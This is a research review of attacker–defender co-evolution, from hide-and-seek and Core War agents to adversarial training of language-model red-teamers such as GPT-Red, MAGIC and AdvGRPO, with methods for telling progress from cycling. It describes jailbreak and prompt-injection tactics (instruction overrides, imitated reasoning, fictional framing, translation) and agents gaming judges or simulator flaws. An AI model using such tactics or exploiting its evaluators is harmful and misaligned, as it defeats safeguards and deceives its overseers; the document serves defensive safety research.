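When the hiders began building shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main part of the game. Surf defence did not show up in the reward, but the number of boxes locked during preparation rose when the hiders learned it. Surfing increased box movement only slightly, so it would be easy to miss without watching the games. The statistics recorded how far objects moved but not in which direction, so they could not distinguish a ramp moving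 towards a shelter from one moving away.

The sequence depended on the set-up. When Baker and colleagues used much smaller training batches, the agents never reached ramp defence. With no walls and one agent per team, only two phases appeared, and the hider ran away using boxes as movable shields. In a simpler arena where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders instead countered ramp use by pulling the ramp into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

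Other tactics, like surfing, relied on flaws in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the first version of the arena had no boundary, so agents learned to run away for ever. In another case, hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but surfing surprised them. They had expected the sequence to end with ramp defence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the six strategies.

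Baker and colleagues also tested whether what the agents had learned was useful outside the game. They trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and compared them with networks that started from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight to each side. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than networks starting from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters in the game.

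Agents in each new phase responded better to their current opponents, but tests of agents from all six phases showed no general rise in ability. Scores for locking a box and returning rose with every phase, and agents from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. But agents from the first phase were by far the best at counting hidden boxes, and later agents had lost this ability. Scores on the two building tasks had little to do with phase.

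*AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, which see only first-person images from a neural renderer. The agents in the 2019 experiment received the positions of visible objects directly. As in 2019, a hider blocked an entrance, and a seeker carried a ramp to a wall and climbed over. When one jump fell short, the seeker moved the ramp closer and tried again.

In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) evolved many different strategies for each side, instead of one robust player, in three games: Pong, a cat-and-mouse game, and a game with several pursuers and evaders. Choosing the next opponents by their tournament results produced stronger and more varied strategies than choosing them by how differently they behaved.

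### Core War: similar results from different code

In Core War, programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to crash each other. A warrior may scatter fatal instructions through memory, copy itself to many places or search for its enemy before striking. Every warrior plays by the same rules, so there are no separate attackers and defenders. In *Digital Red Queen*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies the warriors. The first round evolves a warrior to beat a starting program. Each later round evolves a new one to beat the starting program and all previous champions, which stay fixed.

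As a baseline, the researchers ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96% of the human warriors, but each was specialized against one opponent and on average beat or tied only 28%. The researchers then made 96 longer runs from different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. The share that a champion beat or tied, which they call its generality, rose on average over the rounds. One of the warriors they selected as examples reached 85%.

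Generality rose even when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion. These runs also contained cycles, which the researchers counted as groups of three champions that beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors pattern, so cycling and improvement can occur in the same run. Extending the list of opponents from one past champion to ten cut the number of cycles by 77%. Generality may have risen even with one opponent because every round began its search from all the earlier champions, so old code could survive after the warriors that used it had dropped off the list.

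Champions from separate runs also began to perform more alike. The researchers scored each champion against all the human warriors, and these score profiles varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The champions' code stayed as varied as before, as measured by numerical representations of the program text. Within each run, the profiles also changed more slowly in later rounds. The method partly explains this slowdown, because adding one opponent matters less when the list is longer, but it does not explain why separate runs became similar.

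The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Their fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The profiles also record only results, so two warriors that win the same fights in different ways count as alike. Splitting into many parallel processes may be part of a good general strategy. Among the candidates archived from the searches, warriors that did this had the best average results, probably because an opponent has to stop every one of the processes.

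### Influence accounts and the detectors that look for them

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) train simulated social-media accounts, the attackers, against a detector, the defender. The accounts imitate state-backed campaigns from Twitter's archives. They choose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, while a separate model writes the text. The detector reads an account's history one post at a time and decides whether to keep watching, flag the account or clear it. The two sides train in turn, sometimes against saved versions of each other.

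Tian and Rizoiu rewarded some accounts for avoiding detection, some for attracting engagement and some for both. Some accounts trained against a fixed detector first and were then rewarded only for avoiding detection. They slowed down and retweeted less, so they looked more like ordinary users. A detector trained only on the archived campaigns took an average of 9.1 steps to decide about these accounts, compared with 3.2 for the original imitations. Other accounts with the same reward started as plain imitations of the archived campaigns and stayed much closer to that behaviour. Their training also penalised them for departing from it, so their starting point was not the only cause.

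The reward for engagement could push accounts the other way. Accounts with earlier engagement training learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, while the original imitations waited about ten minutes. A model predicted the engagement, since no real users took part. The detector had learned the same pattern of fast, emotional retweeting from the archives. During this training, the score of a frozen detector rose from 0.73 to 0.92, although only the accounts had changed.

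The detectors also changed. One trained against accounts with practice in evasion took 6.2 steps on average to flag an account, compared with 4.8 for a detector trained only on the archives, and it missed 29% of adaptive accounts instead of 43%. But the improvement was narrow. When Tian and Rizoiu froze this detector and trained new accounts to evade it, it missed 31% of the accounts that had prior practice but 64% of those that began as plain imitations. A detector trained on accounts from all ten set-ups, in order from easiest to hardest, missed 18% to 23% in the same test.

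The study describes the final strategies in more detail than the changes that led to them. Training stopped when both sides' results had levelled off or when training reached a fixed limit. The study mainly compares starting behaviour with late behaviour, so it could miss an account that dropped a habit and later resumed it.

### Why the patterns differ

The predators and prey returned to old strategies because they could do little to improve their current ones. Their contest resembles the three-tactic game with one guard. The hiders kept their earlier defences, and in the last phase they locked the ramps, locked the boxes and built a shelter before the seekers could move. This resembles cumulative patching with invention. Baker and colleagues doubt that the arena allows any phases beyond the six seen. Small teams of hiders already lacked the time to apply every patch, so old attacks might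 start to work again.

The six phases show that the agents kept finding new tactics, but this doesn't prove that they played better. Late seekers might not beat early hiders in every arena. Simione and Nolfi have more direct evidence of progress, because they tested robots against opponents from earlier and later generations.

A flaw in the simulator can end a contest or prolong it. When the hiders ran away forever, the seekers had no useful response, and the contest could continue only after the researchers changed the rules. The hiders could counter surfing within the rules, so it led to another phase. The agents could not distinguish an intended tactic from one that exploited a flaw, since both earned the same reward. The researchers could not list every tactic in advance, so if they had tracked only the ones they expected, they would have had no label for surfing.

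Researchers can see convergence only by comparing separate runs. In hide-and-seek, separate runs could easily pass through similar phases because the objects in the arena allowed few alternatives. The Core War result is more striking because the runs began with different programs, although the same language model wrote the changes in all of them, which may have made them more alike. Among the influence accounts, the objective explained 69% of the variation in how much better they survived detection, and the starting policy explained another 18%. Accounts with the same reward still ended up with different posting habits. From a single run, researchers can therefore find one strategy that works against a particular opponent, but they learn little about how many others would have worked.

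## Which shifts have been seen when language models attack and defend?

An attacker model writes a text, a defender model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Unlike a seeker in hide-and-seek, which could only move, grab and lock, a language model can write any text. Nobody can list its tactics in advance, so researchers learn which ones it uses by reading or labelling its output.

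Researchers have pitted attacking and defending language models against each other in rounds since at least 2023. That year, Ge and colleagues published MART, and Ma and colleagues described red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) as a multi-round game. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that methods like MART still relied on partly fixed or offline attackers, and that real co-evolution began with later systems in which both sides learn from live play.

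### Kinds of attack and their judges

In a jailbreak, the attacker plays a user who wants an answer that the defender's developers forbid. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker also writes to the defender, but tries to make it break an instruction from someone with more authority, such as the company that runs the application. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material, such as an email, web page or file, that the defender will read while working for someone else.

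*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an indirect attack continue throughout a task. The attacker can plant several texts and read the defender's visible actions in between. The defender earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 whenever the attack succeeds. The −1 applies even if the defender completes the task, since it could make a purchase correctly and still leak a passcode.

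A program can judge some of these contests, for example by checking whether a reply contains a secret number. Judging whether an answer is harmful usually requires a language model, and the choice of judge affects what the attacker learns. Wen and colleagues gave the same replies to two judges and found similar attack success rates, 25.6% with GPT-4o and 24.1% with the classifier Qwen3Guard. But GPT-4o also gave partial scores, and its average harm score was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the classifier's 0.24. An attacker trained on the partial scores would be rewarded for many replies that the classifier counts as failures.

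Both sides also learn to exploit the judge, much as the hiders and seekers exploited their simulator. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender was told to avoid special symbols, the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking program marked the reply as a violation. They report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in long conversations often wrote out the harmful answer themselves instead of trying to get it from the defender. They now give no reward to prompts that contain headings, numbered lists or code blocks. They also withhold the defender's reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages would be an easy way to evade the judge. A new tactic may therefore raise the ASR by fooling the judge rather than the defender.

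### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. In each iteration of the cycle outlined earlier, the algorithm samples a task, chooses where to place the attack and what it should achieve, lets the attacker draft and submit an attack, checks the attack and the task, inserts the attack and lets the defender continue, computes both rewards, and updates both models. The attacker receives some background, such as the user's latest message, and the algorithm discards the attacker's trial runs.

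The validity checks, run by programs and language models, keep the attacker from winning by means that no real outsider has. An outsider might control part of a web page, for instance, but not the search tool that fetches it or the file in which users keep their standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require the attack to match the tool's normal output format. In jailbreak tasks, the checks reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation, and attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or similar change. Wallace and colleagues assessed the checks by inspection and found them highly effective.

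The trial runs make strategy shifts harder to recognise. The attacker can revise a draft after sometimes seeing everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its words. In one test, an attacker with no special training did better by revising an attack over successive queries than by using the same number of queries on independent attempts. GPT-Red learned to write code that tries many variants at once, and to find a secret number by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

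To find a strategy shift, researchers have to compare attackers from different checkpoints in the same situations. An attacker that switches tactics during an episode hasn't necessarily shifted its strategy, because the same policy might make the same switch every time it meets the same defender.

### Dips, patches and the order of tactics

The evidence on how GPT-Red's tactics change comes from separate, controlled runs on direct prompt injection. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, and the defender started as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The dips in training ASR described earlier occurred in these runs. Wallace and colleagues attribute them to the defender patching a tactic before the attacker finds its next one.

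Researchers also read the attacks and found that early in training, the attacker mostly wrote simple overrides, which tell the defender that new instructions cancel the old ones. More complex tactics appeared only later. The best known is imitated reasoning, in which the planted text resembles the private notes the defender writes while working through a problem. The defender then treats the attacker's instruction as its own earlier conclusion and acts on it.

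This account of the dips is the researchers' qualitative interpretation. To test it, they could save the attacks from just before a dip and replay them on defenders from before and after it. The attacks would fail much more often against the later defender if it had learned to block the tactic, but would succeed about as often if the attacker had simply dropped a tactic that still worked. Counting each tactic at every training step would also show whether the attacker took up its next tactic before or after the old one stopped working.

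The move from simple to complex tactics could also happen without any change in the defender. Simple overrides are short and familiar, so an attacker may find them first. A matching run against a frozen defender would show how much of the sequence depends on the defender's learning.

Defenders can learn to resist a particular tactic. OpenAI found that imitated reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this resistance came from training a later product and doesn't show what happened during any dip.

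### Later attackers against earlier defenders

Wallace and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved defenders on one instruction-following task. Later attackers did better against almost every defender checkpoint, while the earliest attackers did badly against all of them. This is evidence against simple cycling, in which the attacker trades old tactics for new ones of equal strength and should therefore do worse against some defenders. The attacker may still have lost some old tactics, because one new tactic that works on every defender could hide the loss of several others.

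The defenders also improved, with fairly steady gains in resistance to direct prompt injections they had not seen in training. Their resistance rose fastest and ended highest when they trained against an attacker that was also learning. Defenders trained against frozen attackers ended up weaker, even when those attackers could test drafts before submitting them.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which researchers call mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues report that adding more defenders helped, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, because a single tactic no longer worked on all of them. They also trained attackers without updating the defender. These attackers did well against the model they had trained on but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse.

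To show the effect of several opponents, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks worked on their original target but failed on some of the others, and they conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

The nine defenders were frozen, so this experiment shows specialisation without co-evolution. It also does not show how different the attacks were. Two attacks may use the same tactic with small differences in wording that affect one model but not another. An attack on a weak defender may also fail on a strong one because the strong one resists more attacks of every kind. Labelling the tactics would help to separate these explanations.

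OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the two models did not learn together. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had generated attacks for training previous models. Attackers and defenders at OpenAI therefore adapt to each other both within a training run and from one product release to the next. The dips and checkpoint comparisons describe only the changes within a training run.

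### Twenty starting strategies and their combinations

MAGIC (Wen et al., February 2026) gives the attacker a wide choice of tactics before the contest starts. It uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues argue that when one model plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, its updates pull the same weights in opposite directions.

An ordinary language model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite a harmful request. Wen and colleagues therefore trained their attacker on 8,800 rewritten requests, made by applying 20 strategies to each of 440 originals. Six strategies change the style, for example with slang or role-play. Five use persuasion, four encode the text and five translate it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied reasoning that could lead from each original to its rewritten version.

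The defender and attacker then take turns training, each for 15 steps against the other, which is frozen. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a small bonus or penalty for formatting, so the game is close to zero-sum. Half the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them.

Because the defender sees the attack before it responds, Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium than the usual one. The defender must give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never writes. If a refusal or other safe reply is always available and earns at least 0, a defender at this equilibrium never gives a reply that earns less than 0, because the safe reply would be better. The proof is sound, but the defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker writes, so training offers no similar guarantee for other prompts.

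Wen and colleagues used 320 harmful requests to test attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Their heatmap shows that the attackers improved early and the defenders adapted quickly. Later attackers made less progress and the results leveled off, which Wen and colleagues interpret as an approach to equilibrium. But the results would also level off if the attacker had stopped exploring.

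A second experiment gives a better idea of what the two sides had learned. Wen and colleagues compared the trained attacker with an untrained one by having each rewrite the same 600 harmful requests once.

| Defender | ASR of untrained attacker | ASR of trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
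| MAGIC's own defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The attacker had become stronger against models it had not trained with, but had no advantage against its own training partner. Part of the levelling-off is therefore probably because the defender had adapted to this attacker's style. The defender had also become more resistant to attacks in general, as training it from Qwen2.5-7B cut even the untrained attacker's ASR from 37.3% to 10.5%.

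MAGIC claims that its attacker developed new combinations of strategies. In one example, the attacker turned a direct request into role-play and then translated the whole prompt into French. Both methods were among the 20 starting strategies, but the training examples applied one strategy at a time. Wen and colleagues support the claim with selected cases. To show that reinforcement learning produced the combinations, they would need to compare how often the attacker combined strategies before and after the contest.

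There is broader evidence that the mix of tactics changed. Every 20 training steps, a larger language model sorted the attacker's prompts into 20 categories, which differ from the 20 starting strategies. An attacker that began without examples came to rely on a few tactics, such as inventing a scenario in which the defender has to make decisions. An attacker that began with examples, but none using encodings or translations, moved to a broader mix that included tactics rare or absent in those examples. Starting examples may therefore affect whether an attacker's range of tactics narrows or widens.

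### From single prompts to conversations, and towards fiction

AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, June 2026) also prepares the attacker in advance, but with a curriculum instead of a stock of examples. The attacker first learns to write single prompts for a frozen defender, GPT-4.1. It can then move on to conversations, where it reads each reply before writing its next message and receives a separate reward for every turn. A conversation ends early if the attack clearly succeeds.

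Both stages made the attackers much stronger. Training raised the ASR of the larger of two attackers based on Qwen2.5 from 23% to 79% on single prompts and from 59% to 90% in conversations. The attackers also did well against three models they had not trained on.

Bullwinkel and colleagues co-train a prepared attacker and an ordinary defender, updating them in alternation, ten steps at a time. At first the attacker earns high rewards and the defender does poorly. The defender then learns to give safer replies, and the attacker's reward falls. Both rewards fluctuate before settling after about 500 steps. The reported co-trained defenders faced only single-prompt attackers, so the study doesn't show how tactics change when both sides learn through conversations.

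The curriculum matters because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated and learned less. On WildJailbreak, a set of difficult jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate against the final defender averaged 32% without the curriculum and 22% with it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and the results without the curriculum varied widely.

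AdvGRPO attackers also became repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues print samples for three harmful requests from an attacker trained in the usual way, and nearly all of them present the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Two methods that keep the choice of words more random did little to change this. One produced more varied settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but the attacker still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional context. All these samples come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, so they can't show how an attacker responds to a changing defender.

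Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured a similar drift with both sides learning. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12. A program compared every successful attack with short descriptions of seven tactics and assigned the closest one. The shares changed as follows, with the three runs combined:

| Tactic | First three attacker updates | Last three attacker updates |
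|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 14% | 63% |
| Asking for the content in another format | 53% | 16% |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 17% | 8% |
| Building a harmless-looking context | 10% | 11% |
| Role-play, disguise and claims of authority together | 5% | 2% |

These are shares of successful attacks, so they could change just because the defender learned to block some tactics and not others. Tava later counted all the attacks in the same runs, including failures, and the counts show that the attacker did change what it wrote. Fictional framing rose from about 7% or 8% of all attacks at the start to 74%, 62% and 41% at the end of the three runs.

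The direction of the shift was more consistent across runs than its size. In the last update, fictional framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks in one run but only 32% in another, where building a harmless-looking context had a nearly equal share. Even in that second run, attacks on the same request became more alike, so counting tactics can miss narrowing within each tactic. The labels are also rough, because a program assigned them without human review and gave only one label to an attack that combined two tactics.

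The attacker that Tava trained against a frozen defender also narrowed its range of tactics, and did so earlier than the attacker with a learning opponent. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference in timing may be due to chance. The leading tactic of the attacker facing the frozen defender also alternated between fictional framing and changes of format. In a log of tactics, this would look like cycling in response to the opponent, even though the defender never changed.

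### Where the studies agree and how strong the evidence is

Most of these studies found that the attacker needs some skill before the contest begins. MAGIC first gives its attacker examples, AdvGRPO uses a curriculum, and GPT-Red starts from a very capable model. In CoER, the attacker first learns from successful attacks by two stronger models. *CoDeL* (2026) instead uses a tree search to evolve the attacks while the defender trains.

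Wallace, Bullwinkel and Tava all saw attackers narrow their range when they faced a single defender. MAGIC is a partial exception because its attacker narrowed its range without starting examples but broadened it with them. These findings rest on quite different kinds of evidence, and in some of the experiments the defender was not learning.

| Reported change in tactics | Was the defender learning? | Evidence |
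|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red moves from overrides to imitated reasoning | Yes | Researchers' reading of the attacks, with examples |
| GPT-Red finds specialised attacks for nine defenders | No | Tests of each attack on the other eight |
| MAGIC combines its starting strategies | Yes | Selected cases |
| MAGIC's mix of tactics narrows or broadens | Yes | A language model's labels every 20 steps |
| AdvGRPO settles on fiction | No | Printed samples and measures of variety |
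| Tava's attacker moves towards fictional framing | Yes, in three runs | A program's labels for every successful attack |

The drift towards fiction has the most support. It appeared in two research projects with different defenders and judges, and Tava counted it over whole runs. However, both projects used attackers from the Qwen2.5 family and harmful requests from the same public collection, which may partly explain the preference. The accounts of invention in GPT-Red and MAGIC are plausible, but they rest mainly on examples that the researchers chose. Such examples prove that an attacker can use a tactic, but they don't show how often or when it did.

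The studies disagree about how much a learning attacker helps the defender. GPT-Red's developers found a clear benefit. In MAGIC, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% of the time against one trained with a learning attacker. But in another test, the defender trained with the frozen attacker answered only 81% of harmless requests, while the other answered 94.5%. The learning attacker seems to have helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it did not make the defender more resistant to WildJailbreak attacks.

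In CoER, by Zhang and colleagues, attacks that adapt during a task succeeded 41% of the time against the initial defender. Training the defender on fixed attacks reduced this to 31%, and co-training with current and past opponents reduced it to 26%. The defender then learned from stronger models' examples of completing tasks safely under attack, which reduced the rate to 0.2%. The attacker's weights stayed the same in all these tests, so the 0.2% figure doesn't cover an attacker trained specifically to beat the final defender.

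None of these studies describes an attacker returning to an old tactic because the defender had stopped guarding against it, as Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey robots did. This may be because language models retain learned defenses better than the robots retained their strategies. But the checkpoint comparisons for GPT-Red and MAGIC measure only overall success, so they might not show an old tactic disappearing and returning.

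## How can progress be told from going round in circles?

A training curve records only how current attackers perform against current defenders, so it can stay flat both when the two sides are improving and when they are cycling through the same strategies. To tell which is happening, developers have to test players from different points in training against each other.

### The cross-play matrix

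Developers save checkpoints of the attacker and the defender at the same points in training. After the run, they freeze these checkpoints and have every saved attacker attack every saved defender, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. They put the attack success rates (ASRs) in a cross-play matrix, a table with one row per attacker and one column per defender. The checkpoint comparisons for GPT-Red and MAGIC have this form. An attacker that revises its drafts against the target has to write new attacks for every defender. Replaying old attack texts takes less compute but doesn't test the attacker itself.

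Take two invented runs with five checkpoints each. In the climbing run, attacker t has an ASR of 40 + 10(t − s) per cent against defender s:

| Climbing run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40%** | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | **40%** | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 60% | 50% | **40%** | 30% | 20% |
| Attacker 4 | 70% | 60% | 50% | **40%** | 30% |
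| Attacker 5 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | **40%** |

In the cycling run, the ASR depends only on (t − s) modulo 3, the remainder when t − s is divided by 3. It is 40% for remainder 0, 70% for remainder 1 and 10% for remainder 2. An attacker one checkpoint behind the defender has the same ASR as an attacker two checkpoints ahead, because the strategies repeat every three checkpoints.

| Cycling run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
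|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40%** | 10% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | **40%** | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 70% | **40%** | 10% | 70% |
| Attacker 4 | 40% | 10% | 70% | **40%** | 10% |
| Attacker 5 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 70% | **40%** |

The bold diagonal is what a training curve would show, and it is 40% throughout in both runs.

Each row has a single attacker, so any change along it comes from the defenders. In the climbing run, attacker 3's ASR falls steadily from 60% to 20%, so the defenders improved. Each column has a single defender, and the ASR against defender 3 rises from 20% to 60%, so the attackers improved too. The rows and columns of the cycling run have no such trend. The same three values repeat in bands parallel to the diagonal.

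If only the attacker had learned, the ASR would increase from top to bottom in every column but stay level across every row, and the training curve would rise too. If neither side had learned, every cell would be about 40%.

Testing only the first and last attackers and defenders against each other does not distinguish the climbing run from the cycling run here. The last attacker has an ASR of 80% against the first defender in the climbing run and 70% in the cycling run. The first attacker has an ASR of 0% and 10%, respectively, against the last defender. Both runs therefore look like strong progress on both sides. The cycling is visible in the cells in between, where attacker 5 succeeds 60% of the time against defender 3 in the climbing run but only 10% of the time in the cycling run.

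### CIAO plots and the tartan problem

A player makes historical progress if it does better than its predecessors against past opponents. It makes global progress if it also does better against future opponents and against unrelated ones, such as those from another training run. For attackers, the cells below the diagonal are relevant to historical progress because they record matches against older defenders. For defenders, the relevant cells are above the diagonal, where the matches are against older attackers.

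In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, introduced the CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"), which shows half the matrix. They tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and shaded each cell by the score. They expected steady progress to appear as smooth shading from one corner to the other, and cycling as diagonal stripes.

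Real plots often show neither smooth shading nor regular stripes. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) counted 22 published examples. Eight had smooth shading, four were nearly uniform, and none had regular stripes. The other ten were patchworks of rectangles, like tartan cloth. A rectangle of one shade appears when both sides keep the same strategy for a while, and its edge marks when one of them changes. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling.

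To test this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations, choosing a game simple enough for them to follow every move. In one experiment, each player consisted of three probabilities, one for each move. Small mutations changed these gradually, and the populations went round the cycle about every 40 generations. The plot had diagonal stripes, which became clear after some blurring.

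Cartlidge and Bullock then replaced the probabilities with small programs that chose each move according to the opponent's previous one. Some useful changes to a program needed several mutations, so a population could be stuck for a long time before it suddenly found a reply. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan. Finally, Cartlidge and Bullock kept the programs but let them reproduce at random, whatever their scores. Neither side was now responding to the other, but the plot was tartan again.

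A simple record of moves distinguished cycling from random drift. Cartlidge and Bullock marked the generations in which the best player in one population mostly played rock, and those in which the best player in the other mostly played paper. With selection, paper always followed rock, although two of the eight spells of paper had no rock before them. Under random drift, the marks had no regular order. Cartlidge and Bullock show only one typical run of each kind, but one drift run is enough to establish that a tartan plot can arise without cycling.

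Language-model attackers may well produce a tartan pattern too, since a new tactic can spread quickly once the attacker finds it. Developers would then need to know which tactics the attacker used, and in what order, before calling the pattern a cycle.

### The master tournament and its averages

Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament fills in the whole square, with matches against both past and future opponents. In their picture of an ideal arms race, every predator catches all earlier prey and every prey escapes all earlier predators, so one half of the square is black and the other white. In the square from their best run, the two halves looked much the same.

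They also condensed the square into a curve by adding up each individual's results against all opponents. In the best run, this curve climbed for a while and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different generations in different runs, so the average of all ten was flat. Averaging can therefore hide real gains that the robots later lost, and finding those gains requires looking at each run separately.

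Averaging win rates over opponents is useful, but it can make cycling look like progress. *CATArena* (2025), a set of tournaments for coding agents, uses each agent's average win rate against the whole population because this was steadier than an Elo rating, which changes after every game. In the cycling run above, the five attackers average 34%, 46%, 40%, 34% and 46% over the five defenders. Attacker 5 seems to be 12 points better than attacker 1, but only because the five checkpoints end partway through the second cycle. Over complete cycles, every attacker averages exactly 40%. The climbing run's averages of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% are less ambiguous, since a cycle would have to be longer than the whole run to produce them.

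An average also does not record which opponents a player beats. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, imagine a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498. The master tournament ranks the first strategy higher even if it always loses to the second.

### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen instead keep a list of strategies that starts with the champion of the first generation. A later champion joins only if it beats every strategy already there, so the list itself cannot contain a cycle. They tested this on simulated robots that evolved to collect food and then try to collide with a rival that has less energy. Each comparison between two robots took 288 games, using 144 arrangements of food from each starting side. In 13 runs of 500 generations, the lists reached about 15 strategies on average.

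Most champions therefore face 15 opponents or fewer. Over 500 generations this takes at most about 8,000 comparisons, including those used to choose each generation's champion, while a full master tournament takes 250,000.

Miconi and Channon explain in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that the method can be adapted to two populations by requiring a new strategy to beat all the listed strategies on the other side. Developers who use ASRs also have to choose what counts as a win. Suppose an attacker wins if its ASR is above 40%, a defender wins if it holds the attacker below 40%, and the list starts with defender 1. In the climbing run, attacker 2 joins the list with an ASR of 50% against defender 1, and defender 3 joins by cutting attacker 2's ASR to 30%. Attacker 4 then beats both listed defenders, defender 5 beats both listed attackers, and the list keeps growing.

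The cycling run begins the same way, with defender 1, attacker 2 and defender 3, but no later attacker can join. This is because attackers that beat defender 1 succeed only 10% of the time against defender 3, and those that beat defender 3 succeed only 40% of the time against defender 1.

A stalled list is a useful warning, but a growing list is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Miconi and Channon point out that an individual that was never added to the list may still beat the latest one on it. For example, an old attack that was too specialised to get onto the list may still work against the latest defender.

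They prefer to keep the matrix and look for where an ability disappears. In their experiment, virtual creatures made of jointed blocks compete for a cube. They mark a breakdown in the arms race wherever a champion loses to an opponent that an earlier champion on its own side could beat. For attackers, a breakdown is a drop in ASR as you read down a defender's column. The climbing run has no breakdowns, but the cycling run has one almost immediately, when the ASR against defender 1 drops from 70% to 10%. The ability may recover after a short breakdown, but a long one means it has been lost.

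In one of their runs, for example, the champions of one population after about generation 120 beat and lost to nearly the same opponents as each other, which suggests that evolution had settled on one type of creature. Only two champions, from around generations 310 and 460, could beat the rival champions of generations 410 to 430. The population had thus found a way to beat those rivals some 100 generations before they appeared, and had lost it by the time they did. Average scores would have hidden this, and a dominance list might have included neither champion.

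### How long progress lasts, and against whom

Simione and Nolfi used the full matrix to measure how long their predators and prey kept improving over 150,000 generations. They tested robots from every 10,000th generation against each other in five runs of each of three algorithms. The standard algorithm, described earlier, trains robots against ten varied opponents, gives extra credit for doing well against strong ones, and discards robots that do worse against the rest of the opponents. The simplified algorithm keeps the check against the rest but doesn't select for variety or give extra credit. The plain algorithm has no such check.

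| Algorithm | Historical progress lasted until generation | Global progress lasted until generation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 (predators), 140,000 (prey) | 80,000 (predators), 120,000 (prey) |
| Simplified | 140,000 (both) | 90,000 (predators), 110,000 (prey) |
| Plain | No progress found | No progress found |

The two kinds of progress rest on different comparisons. Simione and Nolfi measured historical progress by comparing a robot's results against old and current opponents. For example, predators from generation 130,000 did better against prey from generation 70,000 than against prey from their own generation. This comparison keeps the predators fixed and changes the prey, as along a row of the matrix. By itself, it shows that the prey had become harder to catch, and the result would be the same if the predators had not changed at all.

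To measure global progress, they held the opponents fixed at generation 150,000 and compared robots from different generations. Predators from generation 80,000 did better against these late prey than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier. This comparison runs down a column, so the difference can be credited to the predators. It is also the harder test, because none of these predators had met such prey before, which may partly explain why global progress seems to have ended sooner.

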